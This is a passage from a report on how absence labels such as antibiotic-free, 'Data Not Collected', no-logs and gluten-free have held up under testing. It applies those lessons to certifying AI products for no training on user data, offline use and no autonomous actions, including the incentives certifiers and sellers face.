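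A government study soon found the same problem at slaughter plants across the country. USDA (2024) first announced that it had sampled 196 cattle at 84 plants, but its Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which approves meat labels, later put the numbers at 189 cattle and 79 plants. FSIS (2024) reports that 37 of the animals, or 20 percent, had antibiotic residues in the liver or kidney. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 14 and 26 percent. The full write-up, *Antibiotic Residues in Cattle Reported to Be Raised Without Antibiotics* (Lehotay, Michlig and colleagues, 2024), counted an animal as positive only if at least two analyses confirmed the drug. Eleven of the animals had more than one antibiotic.

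Smaller tests found similar problems but add less evidence. The advocacy group Farm Forward (2025) had beef from Whole Foods tested in 2020 and found an antibiotic in meat sold under a "No Antibiotics Ever" promise. Sarkar, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Tetracycline, Sulfonamide, and Erythromycin Residues in Beef, Eggs, and Honey*, found residues in every "antibiotic-free" product they bought at farmers' markets in East Tennessee. A 100 percent failure rate is suspicious because their type of test can react to substances other than the target drug.

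The two large cattle studies can't show how many producers lied. Marshall Bartlett, who runs a small farm and slaughterhouse in Mississippi, told Moran (2025, *Federal inspectors find antibiotics in beef, despite label saying otherwise*) that he traced his one positive animal to a neighbour who had treated it and forgotten to tag it. The government's tests couldn't distinguish a single treatment from months of low doses in the feed. They also can't detect drugs that have already left the animal's body, so the share of cattle that had ever received antibiotics may well be above 20 percent.

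Cargill, one of the large companies with a positive result, told Moran there was no evidence that meat above the legal residue limits had reached consumers. Even if that is true, meeting a residue limit doesn't show that the animal never received antibiotics, which is what the label promises.

### What the government did about it

USDA responded mostly with advice. In its August 2024 guideline, it strongly encourages meat companies to test animals routinely before slaughter, or to use an outside certifier that does. FSIS (2024) told inspectors in a notice that the guideline is not a regulatory document and that plants don't have to use it. In George Washington University's *USDA Releases Updated Guidelines to Strengthen Meat and Poultry Guidelines* (2024), Price called for compulsory testing that would also cover companies whose labels were already approved.

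FSIS sent 27 letters asking companies with positive results to find the cause, and told them it would take no immediate enforcement action over individual tests. The public learned the companies' names only after Farm Forward obtained the letters through a freedom of information request. Moran reported that, by May 2025, the department had taken no further step towards requiring outside checks.

FSIS can set a firm standard for a voluntary claim. Under its *Constituent Update* (2025), companies may use "Product of USA" from 1 January 2026 only on products from animals born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the United States. No comparable rule on antibiotic testing appears to have followed, so a company can still get the antibiotic label approved without testing any animals.

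Price and his co-authors also noticed that the scheme penalizes honest ranchers. A rancher who treats a sick animal has to sell it as ordinary beef, after months of paying for the more expensive diet. They proposed a fund to cover that loss. An AI company that discovers it has accidentally trained on some labelled chats would face a similar temptation to keep quiet. To learn about such accidents, a scheme should leave companies better off reporting them than hiding them.

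### Apps that "collect no data"

Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020. Developers fill them in, and Apple doesn't verify them. The strongest label, "Data Not Collected", is an absence claim and appears on the product pages of well over a hundred thousand apps.

Ali, Balash and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty is the Best Policy*, used language models to read the privacy policies of 474,669 apps and compared the results with the apps' privacy labels. About 97 percent of the 172,924 apps labelled "Data Not Collected" had a policy that indicated otherwise, and roughly three-quarters had one that mentioned collecting data linked to the user's identity.

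The share of these labels that are false may be lower than 97 percent. A policy may cover a company's website and all its other products as well as the app. Lawyers often reserve rights that the company may never use. Many small developers copy a template, and Ali and colleagues found that 65 percent of the policies they checked resembled one. The language models also make mistakes, particularly when a policy explains something over several paragraphs. Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone and the recipient stores it for longer than it takes to answer the request. A weather app could therefore carry the label accurately if it sends a location to get a forecast and the recipient deletes the location right after replying, even though the app's policy mentions location data.

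Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, compared the data that iPhone apps sent with what their privacy labels declared. They filled an iPhone with made-up data, such as a random device name, then installed 1,687 popular apps one by one. They opened each app, left it untouched for a minute, and searched its traffic for the made-up data. At least 276 apps sent data that their labels didn't declare. That is 16 percent of all the apps tested, or about a quarter of the 1,046 that had labels.

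The sample included 168 apps labeled as collecting no data. The table compares the results for these apps with those from the policy study and from an earlier check in which Kollnig and colleagues looked for tracking code inside apps (cited by Ali and colleagues).

| Evidence against the "no data" label | Share of such apps | Why the figure may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy mentions collecting data | 97% | The policy may cover more than the app |
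| App contains tracking code | 80% | The app may never run the code |
| App sent the phone's operating system version | 55% | The data is minor, and the recipient may not have stored it |
| App sent the phone's location | 5% | The test missed anything sent after the first minute |

Apple's label could be made to look accurate or unreliable by quoting only the 5 percent or only the 97 percent. The traffic results are the better evidence because they describe the apps' behaviour, but whether they show the label to be wrong 5 or 55 percent of the time depends on whether an operating system version counts as "data". It probably should, since Apple's own categories include technical diagnostics. A scheme owner who leaves such a definition vague cannot measure the label's accuracy later.

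Newer checks haven't found much improvement. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81 percent misrepresented their data practices in Google's equivalent of the label. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) describes earlier research on Google Play that found developers reporting both too much and too little. Developers gain nothing by reporting data collection they don't do, so many of these errors must come from confusion.

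Much of the confusion comes from code that other companies wrote. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) compared the traffic of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset with their privacy labels. Sending a type of data without declaring it accounted for 63.1 percent of violations, most often with diagnostic data, usage information or device identifiers. When a label denied collecting data that the app did collect, the cause was much more often another company's code than the developer's own. Koch and colleagues also found that the planted data mostly went to outside services. A developer can therefore make a false statement in good faith, and so could an AI company that sends chats through three vendors.

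### Energy Star before and after outside testing

Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances, is one of the few schemes that moved from self-reported figures to outside testing. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported on a covert test in which its investigators invented four companies and submitted 20 fake products. The programme approved 15 of them, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol and a "room air cleaner" that was an electric heater with a feather duster attached. Real businesses then contacted two of the invented companies to ask about buying their products.

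The test showed that almost anyone could get the label, but not that shoppers were buying bad appliances. The inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the scheme, had recently tested 60 labelled products, and all but one met the standard. Most manufacturers had told the truth, so buyers who trusted the label were usually right. But their trust was not warranted, because the programme would also have accepted false claims.

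From 2011 the agency required manufacturers to have a recognised laboratory test their products and an independent certifier approve them. Certifiers also had to retest a share of the labelled models each year, typically about a tenth, using units from shops or warehouses where possible. Pass rates in these checks have generally been above 90 percent, which is not clearly better than 59 out of 60, so the reform may have changed the label's accuracy very little. But it gave people a new reason to believe the label, because a manufacturer that inflated its figures would now have to get past a laboratory and then a possible retest.

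### VPNs that keep "no logs"

Testers can't take a cloud service to a laboratory as they can an appliance, because it runs on the seller's computers. The closest existing case to a "never trains" label comes from virtual private network (VPN) companies, which route their customers' internet traffic through their own servers. Many promise to keep no logs of that traffic. Customers can't check whether a company keeps this promise, but police and courts sometimes check it.

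Several VPN companies have done well when investigators sought customer data. In 2016 the FBI asked Private Internet Access about a suspect in a bomb-threat case, and the company could say only that the IP addresses belonged to servers on the US East Coast. Turkish investigators seized an ExpressVPN server after the murder of the Russian ambassador and found nothing that identified the customer. In 2023 Swedish police came to Mullvad's office with a search warrant and, by Mullvad's account, left without any customer data.

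Other VPN providers did badly. IPVanish advertised "zero logs" but in 2016 gave US investigators a customer's connection records. PureVPN also claimed to keep no logs, but its records helped the FBI identify a stalker in 2017. PureVPN replied that it had never logged what customers did online, only when and from where they connected. A well-worded label has to make that distinction in advance. In 2020 security researchers found an exposed database of user activity from seven VPN apps, all of which had promised to keep no logs.

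A court order is a better test than most audits because the company risks prosecution if it hides what it has. But investigators ask about one customer or seize one server, and companies publicise the cases they win, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from court orders.

The larger VPN companies hire accounting or security firms for regular checks. The auditors usually interview staff and inspect a selection of servers over a few weeks, and a company could in principle switch logging on the day after they leave. PureVPN later hired KPMG on terms that let the auditors arrive at any time without notice. Unannounced audits would suit AI companies too, because a company would have to comply with its label all year to be sure of passing.

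### Why gluten-free has held up

The "gluten-free" label has a much better record. *Gluten detection in foods available in the United States* (Sharma, Pereira and Williams, 2015) tested 275 foods with the label and found that three (1.1 percent) exceeded the legal limit for gluten. Of 186 foods that listed no wheat, rye or barley but didn't carry the label, 36 (19.4 percent) exceeded it. A coeliac patient who picks the labelled food therefore cuts the risk of getting one over the limit from about one in five to about one in ninety, so the label gives information that the ingredient list doesn't. The US Food and Drug Administration later sampled more than 250 labelled products and found only one over the limit.

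US law doesn't require certification or even testing for the label, so it is often a self-declaration, like Apple's. The difference is in the consequences for a company whose label is wrong.

Gluten stays in the food, so a rival, a patient group or a regulator can buy a box and have a laboratory test it without the manufacturer's permission. Many people with coeliac disease become ill within hours of eating gluten, so for them the label describes something close to an experience attribute, one that buyers can judge by using the product, and they complain when it is wrong. In October 2015 General Mills recalled about 1.8 million boxes of Cheerios after wheat flour got into a batch labelled gluten-free. The company already had strong reasons to want the label to be true, and the public recall gave it another.

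Evidence of a drug in beef fades as the drug leaves the animal, no shopper falls ill straight away, and the government sent letters to the companies that failed its tests. Evidence about apps is easier to get. Koch and colleagues needed little more than an iPhone and a computer, and argued that Apple could run the same check before approving an app. Outsiders could test Apple's label, but it still failed because Apple, which has the power to remove apps, wasn't checking.

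Outsiders can test an AI product's "offline" claim without the seller's help, as they can a gluten-free label. A claim about training is more like the beef label, so a scheme can't rely on rivals and customers to find the cheats and has to catch nearly all of them with its own tests.

### Setting the rate

How often should a certifier test, then? Let f be the share of labelled products it tests each year, and d the chance that a test catches a product that breaks its claim. If the tests are independent, the chance that such a product escapes for t years is

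(1 − fd)ᵗ

If a certifier tests one product in ten each year, a false label has a 59 percent chance of lasting five years, even if the test is perfect. That may be tolerable for appliances, where there are thousands of models and an inefficient fridge wastes a little electricity. There are far fewer AI assistants, so a certifier could test every one annually. A false label would then have only a 3 percent chance of lasting five years, even with a test that catches half of all breaches.

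That result depends on the tests being independent, and they aren't if the certifier repeats the same test every January. A seller that has learned to pass that test, or that breaks its promise in a way the test can't detect, will pass every time. The certifier should therefore vary the date and the method, and buy the product anonymously, as an ordinary customer would.

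## Who certifies, who pays and when cheating pays

Frequent testing deters a seller from cheating only if the seller would lose more by getting caught than it gains by cheating, and if the certifier is willing to fail a paying customer.

### Why honest sellers need a label

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and the other half are "lemons" worth $4,000. Sellers know which is which but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average, $7,000. An owner who wants at least $8,000 for a good car keeps it. Once buyers realise that only lemons are left, they offer $4,000. The good cars go unsold, even though buyers would have paid more for them than their owners wanted.

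An AI company that keeps its promise not to train on chats is in a similar position to the seller of a good used car, because buyers can't tell it from a rival that breaks the same promise. The honest company gives up valuable training data and earns nothing for doing so, while the rival can use the gain to lower its price or improve its model.

A label helps buyers only if honest sellers are more likely to get it than dishonest ones. Edelman (2009) derives this condition from Bayes' rule in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. In the earlier example of 100 assistants, honest and dishonest sellers were equally likely to carry the self-declared badge, so a well-informed buyer should pay nothing extra for it. With the certifier's test, 86 percent of labelled assistants kept the promise, compared with 7 percent of unlabelled ones. A buyer who would pay $19 a year for certainty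 that the promise is kept should pay about $15 a year for the label. That premium lets an honest seller recover what it loses by not training on chats.

However, an AI company can start training on chats the day after it gets the label, whereas a car is already good or bad when its owner sells it. The scheme therefore has to select honest companies and also keep them honest after they are certified.

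### When cheating pays

Suppose a labelled company is deciding whether to train on its users' chats. Let g be its gain from doing so, q the chance of exposure, L the label premium it would lose if exposed, and F the penalty it would pay. Cheating brings in g for certain and costs L + F with probability q, so a company that cares only about money stays honest if

q(L + F) ≥ g

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gains $3 per user by cheating and loses a premium of $15 per user if it is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the lost premium and the penalty must total at least $30 per user to deter cheating, so the penalty must be at least $15. If the chance is 2 percent, the total must be at least $150 and the penalty at least $135. For a company with ten million users, the minimum penalty is $150 million in the first case and $1.35 billion in the second.

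This assumes that the company would rather carry an honest label than no label, and not every company would. If chats are worth $40 per user to a company, it won't give them up for a $15 premium, so it chooses between a false label and no label. The false label earns it $15 per user unless someone exposes it, so the company goes without a label if q(L + F) ≥ L.

| Chance of exposure (q) | Penalty per user that keeps a seller honest when chats are worth $3 | Penalty per user that keeps out a seller when chats are worth $40 |
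|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $60 |
| 10% | $15 | $135 |
| 2% | $135 | $735 |

A penalty that works on ordinary sellers can therefore be far too small to deter applications from the companies that most want user data, which is how adverse selection starts. An entry test that such companies would probably fail reduces the problem, but only if they can't change their conduct after passing.

The chance of exposure is also lower than the test's detection rate, because the certifier must first choose the product for testing and, after detecting a breach, must win the dispute with the seller and tell the public. If a scheme's tests catch half of all cheats but the scheme exposes only one in ten of those it catches, q is 5 percent.

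Some sellers have little to lose. A start-up that expects to close within months has little reason to protect next year's premium, and no court can collect $150 million from a company with $1 million in the bank. A scheme could require a deposit or insurance from small sellers, though that would also burden honest ones. Against sellers with little to lose, a technical barrier is probably more useful than a larger fine.

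Penalties work best when the label covers something the seller already knows. A company knows whether it put chats into a training set, but it may not know how often its assistant buys something without approval. A certifier's test of autonomous actions may produce information nobody had before, and an honest seller might pay for the test even without a label.

### Liability in a laboratory market

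Economists have tested which rules keep sellers honest when buyers can't judge what they need. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 students play buyers and sellers for small sums of real money over 16 rounds. Each buyer had either a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and didn't know which. The seller posted prices for a cheap treatment and an expensive one, and learned which the buyer needed only if the buyer agreed to trade. The expensive treatment solved either problem, but the cheap one solved only the minor problem.

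Two of the rules they varied matter here. Under "liability", the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the buyer's problem. Under "verifiability", the seller had to charge for the treatment it had provided, as if the buyer could see which one it was. Theory predicted that either rule alone would make the market work perfectly. The table shows the results when buyers met sellers at random and couldn't recognise them later. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

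| Rule | Meetings that led to a trade | Efficiency | Average buyer's earnings per round, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 1.06 |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | 81% | 2.37 |

Buyers who refused to trade received 1.6 points, so without liability the average buyer would have done better to stay out of the market. Verifiability made almost no difference. Sellers who had to bill honestly still gave the cheap treatment to 60 percent of the buyers who needed the expensive one.

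Reputation didn't solve the problem either. When buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but had neither rule to protect them, the trading rate rose from 45 to 63 percent. Sellers also billed more honestly, charging the higher price for the cheap treatment 62 percent of the time, down from 88. But they still undertreated 56 percent of the buyers with major problems, compared with 53 percent before. A bad label could likewise increase trade without improving what buyers get. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but it didn't reliably reduce undertreatment.

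These results support liability for AI labels less strongly than they seem to. The experiment's software enforced liability, so a seller couldn't break the rule even by accepting a penalty. The rule was therefore more like a technical barrier than a lawsuit that a user might lose. Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability is difficult to impose in real markets, partly because a court may not be able to establish what happened.

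Testing may still be useful even though verifiability failed in the experiment. There, "verifiability" covered only whether the bill matched the treatment, so a buyer could receive an honest bill for a treatment that didn't work. A laboratory that checks whether an assistant sends data, by contrast, tests the promise itself.

The goods in the experiment also differ from AI products in what buyers learn after the purchase. Buyers in the experiment knew what they had earned after each round, so they found out when a treatment had failed, and those who had just been undertreated were less likely to trade in the next round. Dulleck and colleagues separate such goods from organic food and dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers know what they want but never learn whether they got it. An assistant labelled "never trains on your data" is in the second group. If the label is false, users have no bad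 experience to learn from, so a falsely labelled assistant could keep selling for longer than a bad treatment did in the laboratory.

### How a certifier can profit from saying little

Sellers usually pay for certification, and they can switch to another certifier. If a certifier collects its main fee only when a product passes, it loses that fee whenever it refuses one, and it may also lose years of renewal fees.

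Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Under one reform, agreed with New York's attorney general in 2008, banks paid an agency for its initial review even if they then chose another agency for the rating. A label scheme can go further by charging the same fee whether a product passes or fails.

Even a certifier that never lies may choose to tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. Suppose, for example, that five assistants are worth $10, $12, $14, $16 and $18 to buyers, who can't tell them apart and assume that any uncertified assistant is the worst. If the certifier passes all five, buyers pay the average, $14, for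 a certified assistant and $10 for an uncertified one. Each seller will pay up to $4 for the mark, so the certifier can collect $20. If the certifier published each assistant's exact value instead, the weaker sellers would have little reason to pay, and no single fee would bring in more than $12.

The seller with the best product would prefer a more informative mark, and a rival certifier could offer one. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But that result depends on buyers understanding what each mark means. If buyers trust two similar marks equally, sellers will choose the one that is cheaper and easier to get, and competition will lower standards.

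*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) likewise predicts that simple pass/fail certificates will dominate when sellers choose the test. In its model, a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard than sellers would choose, but reduces testing to raise its revenue. A single official AI label might therefore have strict rules but few tests.

A pass-or-fail result suits an absence claim, since a product either sends data or doesn't. But the same badge could rest on 30 sessions without an unapproved action or on 30,000. The economics paper *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential. An AI scheme should publish at least the number of tests and the failure rate those tests can rule out.

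Cheap certification is already a problem in the software industry. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks (IANS, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). Inc. reported that Delve had claimed more than 1,000 customers. The allegations come from one unnamed person, but the concern extends beyond Delve. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, warns company directors that as low-cost audits spread, it becomes harder to tell a credible audit from a rubber stamp. Shoppers, who have no internal auditors to help them, are likely to find it harder still.

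### What happened to the TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe, which began as a non-profit, sold privacy seals to websites, including those of Microsoft and eBay. To find out whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than others, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages sent to it. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and checked for spyware.

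Among roughly half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor's tests marked 5.4 percent of those with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5 percent of those without one. A shopper who knew nothing else about two sites would have been safer choosing the one without the seal.

Sites with complicated features might be more likely both to seek a seal and to fail tests, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms. TRUSTe's sites still did worse. They also appear to have got worse over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than 5.4 percent because it includes less popular sites. The trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison because sites that were bad when SiteAdvisor tested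 them may not have been bad earlier.

BBBOnline, a competing privacy seal, did better. Only three of its 287 sites, about 1 percent, were untrustworthy. Edelman credits its stricter checks. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. But the difference between BBBOnline's sites and other sites wasn't statistically significant. Among complex sites, those with BBBOnline's seal were estimated to be less trustworthy than those without it, by a wider margin than for TRUSTe, but that difference wasn't significant either. Three failures are too few to show whether stricter checks worked.

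Stricter checks slowed BBBOnline. It had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates, and later closed the privacy seal to new applicants. A careful AI certifier could lose the market in the same way to one that issues badges within a week.

There are two reasons for caution about the study. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. More importantly, SiteAdvisor tested for things the seal didn't cover. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. A site could follow its privacy policy, deserve the seal and still fill a customer's inbox. The study shows that the seal was a poor sign of a safe site, but it can't show how often TRUSTe's actual claim was false.

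TRUSTe (2006) objected to an early version of the study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one first had to change its policies, practices or website. Edelman had named four bad sites. TRUSTe said that two had left the programme and a third had never been certified but was on the customer list because of a database error. The fourth still had its seal and would have to submit its software to a new programme.

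The database error matters because Edelman relied on TRUSTe's published lists. But even if a quarter of the 50 bad sites were listed by mistake, about 4 percent of certified sites would still be bad. Edelman, an outsider using automated tests, had found problems that TRUSTe had missed. In a comment under the reply, a TRUSTe representative wrote that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out.

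TRUSTe's handling of complaints was just as weak. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its terms also prohibited users from relying on its certifications, a restriction much like the one on Apple's server audit.

TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. The commission also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Its chief executive said that the clients in question had multi-year agreements and that TRUSTe had mostly rechecked them every two years, according to MediaPost's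 *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*.

That payment was less than $200 for each missed check. JD Supra describes it as disgorgement, which means giving up money earned through misconduct. Consumer groups called the sum far too low to deter future violations. According to MediaPost, the FTC replied that the payment reflected "a significant portion" of what TRUSTe's clients had paid for the missed checks.

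The cheating condition also applies to certifiers, which supports the consumer groups' position. If a certifier caught skipping a check only has to return the fee, and the chance of being caught is well below 100 percent, skipping checks is profitable unless the scandal also drives customers away. To deter this, the penalty has to be a multiple of the fee.

### Does it matter who the certifier is?

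Consumers have some preferences about who should certify AI. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2023) surveyed 404 people in the UK, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant considered one kind of certifier and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would approve of it certifying eight uses of AI, such as allocating social housing. The table shows the results alongside each kind of certifier's record.

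| Certifier | Average approval | A case where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 | Energy Star approved a petrol-powered alarm clock |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 | TRUSTe, while still a non-profit, certified bad sites at twice the usual rate |
| Commercial company | 4.19 | TRUSTe, after becoming a company, went on skipping annual checks |
| Self-declaration | 4.17 | Many App Store apps labelled "Data Not Collected" send data |

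Participants approved of the government as a certifier significantly more than they approved of commercial certifiers or self-declaration, but no other two options differed significantly. This preference appeared in health and safety but not in finance or social decisions. Blösser and Weihrauch chose the UK partly because trust in government is low there, so the preference might be stronger elsewhere.

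Participants approved least of companies certifying themselves and of certification by an outside firm, and they rated the two about equally. This is the most worrying result for a scheme owner. The survey may have encouraged it by describing every certifier as testing the AI against the same international standards, which gave participants little reason to suspect that a self-declaration might involve no test. The survey measured approval, not whether people would buy a product or believe a particular claim.

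Practitioners are divided as well. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work with AI or take an interest in it and found mixed preferences between self-certification and outside certification.

Buyers can learn less from a certifier's legal form than the survey participants seemed to think. Edelman's evidence of bad sites comes from TRUSTe's years as a non-profit, when sellers were already paying its fees. Who chooses the tester and how the tester earns its money probably matter more.

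The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

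An AI label scheme could copy all three changes. Sellers would pay a fixed fee to the scheme owner, which would choose a laboratory at random and sometimes have a second laboratory repeat the work. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that random assignment alone would be enough. Repeating the work would also be harder for AI products, because far fewer people can audit a training pipeline than can measure smoke from a chimney.

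### What existing AI schemes check

UL Solutions, the testing company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, already sells a privacy mark for AI products. Its engineers first read the seller's documents. Lee explains in *Safeguarding Data Privacy in the Age of AI* that they then test how the software captures, processes and stores personal data, whether any data leaks from the computer, and whether the product contains undocumented modules that affect privacy. UL Solutions' *AI Data Privacy Marketing Claim Verification* lists many other criteria, including users' consent and plans for handling a data breach. This is much more than TRUSTe did for most websites.

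Lenovo was the first PC maker to earn the mark, for an assistant called Lenovo AI Now, with a certificate that ran from April 2025 to April 2026. The mark's weakness is the wording of its claim. According to UL Solutions' *AI Enabled Personal and Laptop Computers*, the assessment verifies that personal or confidential data "never leaves the PC" or that "appropriate security measures" protect it. A product that uploads everything through a well-secured connection might meet the second half of the claim. A buyer who reads only the first half would think the product worked offline.

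The mark doesn't support a no-training claim either. According to the same page, Lenovo's model is trained in the cloud and then trained further on the user's PC to personalise it. The slogan "never trains on your data" would therefore be false, although local training may be harmless if the data stays on the PC.

The company also gives AI products a transparency score, and Lenovo's assistant received the top grade, "Diamond". According to UL Solutions' *AI Model Transparency*, the score measures how well a product's documentation matches industry standards. A company that trains on every chat could therefore earn a high score by documenting this clearly.

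In March 2026 UL Solutions (2026) announced its first certificates under UL 3115, a set of safety requirements for AI products. The certificates went to an energy management system for data centres and a platform for running smart buildings. The assessment checked, among other things, that people keep essential oversight as these systems become more autonomous. That may be the right test for a system that adjusts a building's cooling, but it is nearly the opposite of certifying that a product takes no autonomous actions.

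Fairly Trained's certificate mainly protects musicians, writers and other creators, not users. Its *Licensed Model Certification* allows a developer to use data that someone with the necessary rights has provided for training under a contract. A chatbot company might meet that rule while training on its users' chats, if the users had agreed to this in the terms of service.

Fairly Trained's fees also illustrate the problem with seller-paid certification. A company with more than $10 million in revenue pays $500 to apply and another $6,000 a year if it passes, so more than 90 percent of the first year's income from such a company depends on certifying it. That doesn't show that Fairly Trained is lenient, and as a non-profit with a cause it has other reasons to be strict. It reviews each certificate annually. Between reviews, according to its *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation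 and credit?*, it expects companies to report any change that would disqualify them, so a company that had begun to cheat would have to report itself.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that businesses use, comes closest to covering both training and autonomous actions. It includes safeguards against "unauthorized training on user information", according to AIUC-1's *The standard for AI agent security, safety and reliability*. It also covers unauthorised actions, which PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* describes as steps outside an agent's intended scope. Certified companies get a detailed audit report and a badge for their website, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. But these safeguards apply only to unauthorised training and actions, so a company may still authorise itself to train on chats through its terms, and an agent whose intended scope includes shopping can buy things without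 asking each time.

AIUC, the organisation behind the standard, writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. The critic Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders answer that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes damage. That is a good answer for losses that customers notice. A business whose agent pays the wrong supplier will file a claim, but a user whose medical question ended up in a training set probably never will. The insurance therefore gives AIUC little reason to look for secret training.

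| Scheme | No training on user data | Fully offline | No autonomous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL Solutions' privacy mark | No, the certified product trains on the user's PC | No, data may leave if security measures protect it | No |
| UL 3115 | No | No | No, it checks human oversight of autonomous systems |
| Fairly Trained | No, it checks rights to the training data | No | No |
| AIUC-1 | Partly, it covers unauthorised training | No | Partly, it covers actions outside the intended scope |

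As of December 2026, no public scheme appears to certify any of the three claims in its strict form for a consumer AI product. An offline label would need the fewest changes. UL Solutions already tests whether data leaves the computer, so it could offer a stricter mark by no longer accepting "appropriate security measures" as an alternative and by testing for every kind of transmission, including crash reports and telemetry. Sellers would then have to decide whether to pay for a stricter mark when shoppers might not notice the difference.

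## Voluntary or compulsory: what IoT security labels have achieved

Since 2019, several governments have created security labels for internet-connected devices such as cameras, doorbells and routers (the "internet of things", or IoT). Shoppers can't judge how secure these devices are by using them. The labels are probably the closest guide to how an official AI label would fare, although security is a matter of degree and whether a product trains on chats is a yes-or-no question.

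### What a scheme owner has to decide

| Country | Is the label compulsory? | Marks | Evidence behind the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Only for Wi-Fi routers | Four levels | The maker's declaration at Levels 1 and 2, laboratory tests at Levels 3 and 4 |
| Finland (ended July 2025) | No | One | Tests |
| Germany | No | One | The maker's declaration, which a government agency checks for plausibility |
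| United States (not yet in use) | No | One | Tests by accredited laboratories |

A voluntary label is easier to launch, but shoppers can't tell what its absence means. A camera without one may be insecure, or its maker may never have applied. If every camera has to carry a label, shoppers won't mistake an insecure camera for a secure one whose maker didn't apply.

A single mark is easy to recognise, but a label with several levels gives makers a reason to keep improving after they pass the easiest one. Testing products is slower and more expensive than relying on makers' declarations.

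The owner also has to decide how much to print on the box. A printed mark can't change after the box leaves the factory, so Germany's label has a QR code that links to a product page on the website of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The US label will have one too. An online record helps only if shoppers scan the code and somebody keeps the record correct. Singapore's public list, for example, gives one Asus router an expiry date a day before its issue date, presumably because somebody typed 2026 instead of 2029.

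### Singapore's four levels

Singapore launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020. A government agency owns the scheme and grants the labels, which show one to four asterisks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) sets out the rules.

| Level | What the product must meet | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default password, a way to report flaws, software updates | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence, such as screenshots |
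| 2 | Every mandatory requirement of a European standard for consumer devices | The same |
| 3 | Level 2, plus good security practice throughout development | Also scans the device's software and phone app for known flaws and malware |
| 4 | Level 3, plus resistance to common attacks | Also checks the declared measures on the device, then tries to break in |

Independent testing starts only at Level 3, where the laboratory also looks for phone apps that request permissions they don't need or send data after the user has refused. The laboratory doesn't check that the device has the security measures its maker declared until Level 4. The break-in attempt must include at least four days in which the testers devise their own attacks, and the device passes if they find no critical or significant weakness. A shopper who compares two asterisks with three may not realise that the third means a laboratory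 has tested the software instead of only reading documents.

Levels would be more confusing on a label stating what an AI product does not do. A one-asterisk "no training" assistant and a four-asterisk one would make the same promise with different evidence behind it, but buyers might think that the first trains on a few of their chats and the second on none. Printing the evidence in words, such as "declared by the seller" or "tested by a laboratory", would be clearer.

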